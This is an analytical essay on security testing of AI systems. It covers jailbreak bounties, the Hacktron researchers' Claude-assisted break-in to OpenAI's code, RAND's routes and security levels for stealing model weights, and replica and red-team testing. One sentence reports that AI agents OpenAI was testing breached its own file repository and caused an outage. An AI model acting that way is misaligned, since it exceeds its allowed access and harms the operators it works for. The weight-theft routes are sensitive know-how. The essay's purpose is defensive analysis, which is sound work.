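In June the team sued for the right to publish, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The recording industry then promised not to sue over a presentation at another conference in August. Scott Craver presented the findings there, though Felten called the outcome only a partial victory, IT World Canada reported. A judge dismissed the team's case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the researchers would have preferred an enforceable ruling but decided to trust assurances from the government and the industry that nobody would threaten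 such research again.

The threat had already discouraged other people. EFF's case file includes a statement from Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had found severe flaws in HDCP, a copy-protection system developed by Intel. Ferguson refused to publish the details because he sometimes visited the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit. His decision kept the details from users and engineers, but pirates could still look for the same flaws.

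SDMI used what Swire calls the military approach in a situation that didn't suit it. Once the technologies were on sale, pirates could have tested them at home for as long as they liked, so suppressing the paper would have delayed them only briefly. Secrecy is easier to justify for a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the organizer should set the terms before anyone starts work, as OpenAI does in its biology bounties, so that people who object can choose not to take part.

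Threatening researchers after they find a flaw also makes them less likely to report the next one privately. Bitfi made a similar mistake when it warned its critics of "consequences" in a tweet it later deleted, according to The Next Web's *Bitfi is threatening the hackers who hacked its ‘unhackable’ crypto-wallet* (2018).

### Can honest testers hide a real attack?

Honest testers create a lot of suspicious activity, and security staff have limited time to investigate it. Suppose a team can check 50 alerts a day and normally receives 50, one of them from a real attack, so it checks the real one. If a contest raises the total to 500 and the team picks 50 at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the real one. If the attack sets off one alert a day for a week, the team still has only about a 52% chance of catching it. A real team would do better by sorting the alerts, but contest entries can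 look very much like attacks.

The tenfold increase in this example matches the one Oracle reported, but Oracle did not say whether the extra scans hid anything. Mitra and Ransbotham provide the best indirect evidence. They found that full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers reported more flaws overall, and suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on times when defenders are busy. Their finding concerns a backlog of flaws rather than contest traffic, but overworked staff could have the same trouble with either.

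The usual precaution is to run the contest apart from the product, on a separate page or in a simulated environment, so that nobody has to look for real attacks among the entries. A standing bounty on a live product, such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, is harder to separate in this way. Asking researchers to register their accounts helps staff sort the alerts, but an attacker can register too, so staff still need to watch those accounts.

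### What each side gains

The table compares open challenges, bounties for vetted entrants, and secret tests by a hired team. An entry marked "argument" may well be true, but nobody has shown it with data.

| Testing | Who benefits | How | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Defenders | They get ideas from people whom a company might never have invited | Evidence: a lawyer was the top performer on Gray Swan's original site |
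| Open | Defenders | Outsiders can see how much work a break took | Evidence: Anthropic published hours and results for its demo |
| Open | Attackers | They hear about a target | Weak evidence from Oracle and Bitfi |
| Open | Attackers | They can practice with quick feedback and no risk of a ban | Argument |
| Open | Attackers | Honest testers hide them, if the test uses the live product | Argument, with indirect evidence from software |
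| Vetted | Defenders | They get working jailbreaks with less risk of a leak | Evidence for the jailbreaks; argument for the lower risk |
| Vetted | Attackers | Flaws stay open because screening or secrecy terms kept out the people who would have found them | Argument, supported by the model of the race between researchers and attackers |
| Secret | Defenders | They can test each layer separately | Evidence: SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |
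| Secret | Attackers | Flaws stay open because a small team missed them or the company ignored its report | Argument |

For AI, nobody appears to have published data on whether a jailbreak challenge increases attacks on the product it advertises, how many entrants later misuse what they learned, or whether contest traffic has ever hidden an attack.

Developers already have some of the data. Anthropic could compare how many accounts repeatedly triggered its classifiers in the weeks before and after it announced the 2025 demo. A rise would not prove that the demo caused it, since new models and news stories also attract people who want to test the limits. But if there was no rise, there would be much less reason to worry about attracting attackers to a well-known chatbot. Misuse by former entrants is harder to measure, because they can open new accounts or use what they learned on another company's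 model.

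## Could the protection of model weights be tested by invitation?

OpenAI has paid outsiders to find ways into its systems since April 2023. In June 2026, three researchers reached its internal code and reported how, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in its systems within a day. A developer can recover from an invited break-in like this, but inviting strangers to try to obtain model weights is much harder.

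### What security bounties already cover

OpenAI's first bounty offered up to $20,000. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 people signed up almost at once and that most early payments were between $200 and $300, though one was $6,500. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced a new maximum of $100,000 for exceptional critical findings.

That is still the highest base reward, because the $172,000 that OpenAI has advertised since November 2026 includes bonuses for high-quality reports and for loyal researchers. According to Pogorelec, a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns at most $30,000 before bonuses. More people will notice the increases lower down the scale, where the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

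Few researchers earn close to the maximum reward. In March 2026, Quinn, a writer for the technology site DIGIT, reported that the program had paid rewards for 417 flaws and that the average payment over the previous three months was about $591.

OpenAI did not mention model weights when it announced these rewards. Its 2025 post says the bounty covers vulnerabilities "within our infrastructure and products," which is broad enough to include the servers that store the weights. A researcher who found a way into those servers could probably report it and get paid, but the announcements don't promise more for this than for a serious flaw in ChatGPT. The separate Safety Bug Bounty covers exposure of OpenAI's secrets, with rewards of up to $7,500.

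Google was more explicit when it launched its AI bounty in October 2025. It listed model theft as a category and offered up to $5,000 for it in its most important products, a quarter of the base reward for the most serious category. That seems very low for a company's most valuable files, but the category is probably meant for thefts through an AI product. A flaw that gave an outsider control of one of Google's servers would presumably belong in its main bounty, where the top reward is $101,010.

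Anthropic accepts reports of vulnerabilities in its own systems through HackerOne, one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. The company does not appear to have advertised a specific reward for gaining access to its model weights or internal research systems.

### What three researchers reached in 72 hours

The three researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work for the security startup Hacktron and used Anthropic's Claude models to help them break into OpenAI. Hacktron made the case public in September 2026. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) quotes its statement that less than 72 hours passed between the initial discovery and access to OpenAI's code.

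The researchers got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and, through it, an internal code repository. The same weakness potentially exposed many ordinary users' accounts, according to Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*. The researchers deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information, and they submitted a harmless proposed change to the code to prove their access.

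Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets." These are valuable but less immediately useful than weights, because someone who steals training code still needs a great deal of computing power to train a model, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough to run it. The published accounts of the break-in do not say that the researchers reached any weights, which are usually far too large to keep in a code repository. It is unclear whether an intruder could have used the code to find a way to the weights.

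OpenAI fixed its part of the problem quickly, about 14 hours after the first report. But one of the two flaws was in software made by others, and Deutscher reports that a fix for it had existed for about a year without reaching OpenAI's system. The company's bounty was open throughout that year. Real attackers could have studied the published fix and looked for systems that still lacked it. Evidence on patches for ordinary software suggests that some attackers do this.

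The timing is the most worrying detail. On June 23 the researchers had an attack that worked on their own test system but failed against OpenAI's. Anthropic released a stronger model the next day, and the researchers used it to get through. Penetration testers who finished on June 23 could have correctly reported that the defense had held. AI progress can make a security test out of date within a day, even if the tested system has not changed.

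OpenAI paid the three researchers $6,500, the same as the largest early reward that Fortune found in 2023. The payment was 11 times the average that Quinn reported, but 6.5% of the maximum then on offer. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that the researchers had spent just under $3,000 on AI use. That left about $3,500 for their combined work, or 28 hours at the $125 an hour that Schneier thought reasonable for a cryptanalyst in 1998.

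The payment looks too low for access to a leading AI developer's internal code. In OpenAI's defense, it was paying only for the flaw on its own side, which might have seemed modest by itself. But attackers care about what a flaw lets them reach, so a program that prices each flaw separately will tend to underpay people who show that two flaws together give access to something important.

OpenAI raised its rewards about seven weeks after Hacktron went public. It also promised to top up bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, which was too late for Hacktron. The researchers may have gained more from the publicity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on November 6 that it was working with their company.

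Outside any bounty, AI agents that OpenAI was testing also compromised a file repository in the company's testing infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. OpenAI reportedly discovered the compromise after the agents caused an outage in early July 2026.

The Hacktron case turned out well because the researchers behaved well. Deutscher writes that they notified OpenAI about three hours after their first success and then took over the employee's account to find out how far the problem extended. If they had copied the code and promised to delete it, OpenAI would have had to take their word. That might be an acceptable risk for code, which loses value as a developer's methods change, but a copied set of weights would keep working.

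### Why weights are harder to test than a safeguard

A developer can't sensibly offer a prize for breaking into its live system, because it couldn't undo a theft of the weights and the publicity might draw other attackers to little-known servers.

A contest would also attract the wrong kind of attack. In 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published the best-known study of how someone might steal model weights. They described 38 routes in nine groups. Some, such as exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password, are familiar from bug bounties. Others involve bribing or threatening employees, tampering with equipment before delivery, or getting into the building.

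Bounty rules normally forbid attacks on third parties, and they should, because neither an employee's family nor the company that makes the cooling equipment has agreed to take part in a security test. But a state intelligence service doesn't follow such rules and will use whichever route is easiest.

Real cases have often involved people or their devices. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology. As an employee, he did not need to break in. SecurityWeek reported an attack on OpenAI in which intruders compromised two employees' devices and stole credential material from the company's code repositories. A bounty limited to servers and products would not have covered either case.

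Nevo and colleagues also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
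| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organizations | 100 experts for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

"Securing AI Model Weights" concluded that no company could then reach level 5, its highest security level, and that doing so would probably require help from governments. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard that did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders.

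The Hacktron break-in belongs near level 2 by cost and time, since it took three people less than three days and less than $3,000 of AI use. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the levels concern weights, which OpenAI may guard much better than code. The researchers were also more skilled than their budget suggests. But RAND wrote its descriptions before AI models could do much of an attacker's work, and a team with a level 2 budget can now probably attempt things that once required a level 3 team. A developer that relies on RAND's 2024 figures may therefore overestimate its own protection.

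### Four kinds of invitation

Nobody appears to have run a public contest to steal a frontier model's weights. But companies and governments have invited outsiders to test similar protections, while keeping the real asset out of reach or letting only a few trusted people near it.

| Invitation | What it would test | What it would miss | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a single component | Whether one barrier holds | Weaknesses in how components fit together; staff, suppliers and buildings | Little, if the component is already public |
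| Inspectable copy | The design and software of the servers that run a model | Physical attacks, research systems and mistakes in the live setup | The design, perhaps including trade secrets |
| Vetted contest on a replica | Whether skilled outsiders can get through several layers | Whatever the replica leaves out | A map of the defenses, to everyone admitted |
| Hired team imitating a state | The live system, including its staff and alarms | Illegal methods and attacks that take years | The worst weaknesses, to a few people |

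### Bounties on single components

Model weights sit on servers that run a lot of ordinary software, and companies can invite outsiders to attack that software without exposing a real model. Google has done this with KVM, an open-source program that separates customers sharing a machine in its cloud. Anyone who breaks out of one customer's section may be able to reach what the others keep on that machine, which could include a model.

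Google launched the contest in June 2024. Entrants book time on a dedicated machine, start inside one section and try to reach the system underneath. A complete escape earns $250,000, considerably more than OpenAI's advertised maximum, and partial successes earn less. Success is easy to define, the design is public and the machine holds nothing worth stealing, so Schneier's objections to hacking contests would probably apply less to this one than to most.

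The hacking competition Pwn2Own added a category for AI software at its Berlin event in May 2025. The targets included programs that companies use to run models and store their data. Entrants demonstrated 28 previously unknown flaws across all categories, seven of them in AI software, and won a little over $1 million in total. A developer that uses the same software benefits from such a contest, even without taking part, if it installs the fixes.

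Bounties on individual components can't find weaknesses in how those components work together. Hacktron's researchers needed two flaws in two different systems, and the owner of either system, testing it separately, might have concluded that the damage would be limited. Component bounties also don't test whether anyone would notice the attack.

A bounty's scope can also exclude the attackers who matter most. Developers hope to protect weights with confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so even the people who run the server can't read it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated several such products with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the server, which a state might get by placing someone in a data center.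 Intel and AMD don't claim that their products stop physical attacks of this kind, so a bounty with the same scope would not have covered it.

Other barriers suit this kind of test better, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it was using such limits when it introduced its stricter standard in 2025. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in less than three hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 116 days, which gives the company far more time to notice. A tester can check whether such a limit works by trying to send out worthless data, although an insider who carried out a disk would bypass the limit entirely.

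### Apple's inspectable copy

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders study a protected AI system. Its Private Cloud Compute servers run AI models for requests too demanding for a phone, and Apple promises that nobody, including its own staff, can read what users send. In October 2024 it released a detailed security guide, some of the source code and a program that lets researchers run the server software on their own Macs. Researchers can take the software apart and send requests to demonstration models.

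Apple also offers rewards for breaking the system. The largest is $1 million, for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code on a server with any privileges. A remote attack that only exposes users' requests earns up to $250,000.

This arrangement avoids one of the main problems with contests, that outsiders can't tell whether they attacked the real product. Apple records the software for its live servers in a public log that it can add to but not secretly alter, and users' devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. A researcher can therefore check that the copy on her Mac is the version that handles real requests. The arrangement also comes much closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than an AI jailbreak contest, because she can study the design.

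Apple's program protects users' requests, though, which nobody at Apple needs to read for the service to work. Researchers at an AI developer do need to work with weights to train new versions, run experiments and investigate failures. A server that nobody can log in to might work well for running a finished model, but it would not protect the copies that staff use for research. RAND's main recommendations in 2024 included reducing the number of such copies and the number of people with access to them.

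Testing a virtual copy also doesn't show whether the physical machine is secure. Apple photographs the components of its servers during manufacturing, seals the machines before shipping and has an outside observer watch some of the checks on arrival. These precautions address tampering by suppliers, but a researcher with a Mac can't test them.

An AI developer that copied the program would give away more than Apple did, because the software that runs a frontier model efficiently may contain some of the algorithmic secrets that the Hacktron researchers could have read. A developer could publish only the parts that control access, but then outsiders couldn't check the rest. Publishing is also riskier for a system that has grown over several years and depends partly on secrecy than for one designed from the start to withstand inspection.

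### Vetted contests on replicas

A replica is a working imitation of a guarded system with nothing valuable inside. In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest on replicas to test new processor designs meant to stop whole classes of software attack. The processors existed only as simulations on cloud hardware and ran mock applications, such as a voter registration system. The organizers had deliberately made these applications vulnerable to see whether the processors would protect them anyway.

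The security company Synack supplied entrants from its vetted pool, and others could qualify through a preliminary contest. More than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours on the attacks and found ten valid flaws. According to DARPA, most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system. Testing each component separately could easily have missed them.

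DARPA got a useful result because the designs were unfinished and the researchers could still change them. An AI developer could use the same approach to check a planned system for storing weights for obvious flaws. Even if the replica is perfect and no participant breaks in, the result is much weaker evidence about whether the system would stop a state.

If a contest of 13,000 hours ends without a break, the method used earlier for jailbreak challenges gives a 95% upper bound of about one break per 4,300 hours. RAND's level 4 attacker has 100 experts for a year, or roughly 200,000 hours. At the upper bound, they would find about 46 ways in. The contest would need about 5.7 million hours without a break to show, with the same confidence, that such a team had less than a 10% chance of finding even one. No organizer could pay for that many hours. These figures also assume that the entrants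 are as good as the state's experts.

A replica is never perfect either. Whoever builds one will usually install current software, which leaves out flaws like the one on OpenAI's forum, where a fix had not been installed after a year. A replica also has no tired administrators, forgotten accounts or contractors with too much access. Copying these faults would make the contest more realistic, but it would also give every entrant an accurate guide to the real system. Vetting entrants reduces this risk less than it does in a jailbreak contest, because a foreign intelligence service has the patience and money to get someone through.

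### Hired teams that imitate a state

The remaining option is to pay a small team to attack the real system as a state would. RAND's researchers recommended that developers hire outside experts for this kind of testing, and OpenAI has done at least some of it. The company said in a 2025 post that the security firm SpecterOps runs continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. The security sprint that OpenAI is planning with Cathedral is a more recent example.

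Only a test by a hired team can show whether a company's defenders would notice someone stealing the weights. A bounty hunter reports a flaw as soon as she has proved it, so the defenders never have to detect her, while a hired team can stay hidden for weeks. With the company's permission, the team can also try to trick employees or walk into a building, and it can stop before taking the weights once it has shown that it could.

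Banking regulators have experience with inviting attacks as a test, and the European Central Bank published a common framework for such tests in 2018. The testers first study which groups would plausibly attack the bank and how those groups work. They then attack the bank's live systems, and only a few people at the bank know about the test. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, under the supervision of their regulators.

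Realistically imitating a state's attack would cost about as much as the attack itself. For RAND's level 4, that would mean 100 experts working for a year. Testers usually save time by starting inside the network, as if an employee had already let them in. This is a sensible way to examine how much damage a single traitor could do, but it doesn't test how hard it would be to recruit one. The testers also can't blackmail anyone, and they are unlikely to have a state's stockpile of secret software flaws. If they fail, the developer has good evidence that criminals would fail too, but weaker evidence that the most capable governments would.

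The team also learns where the defenses are weakest, which makes its computers and staff attractive targets. But a developer can investigate a dozen people more thoroughly than 500 and keep the test quiet. Of the four arrangements, this one covers the largest share of RAND's attack routes, and the fewest people learn about them.

A developer might ask whether it needs outsiders when AI models can search its code. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's models to look for vulnerabilities across over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Staff who can read all the code have an advantage bounty hunters lack, and they don't have to prove their good faith.

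The sprint's results also suggest that finding flaws is only part of the difficulty. OpenAI identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on a running system. Follow-up checks showed that some fixes engineers had approved were not yet in place everywhere. More reports from outsiders would do little to solve that last problem, which resembles the one that helped Hacktron get in. Outsiders are still useful for questioning what staff take for granted and for checking the company's work, since the company would otherwise be the only one assessing it.

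Hired testing gives the public very little information. A European bank's regulator supervises the test and sees the results, while an AI developer can generally decide what to test and whom to tell. OpenAI has named SpecterOps, Cathedral and Hacktron as partners, but it does not appear to have said publicly whether any of them could have reached its weights.
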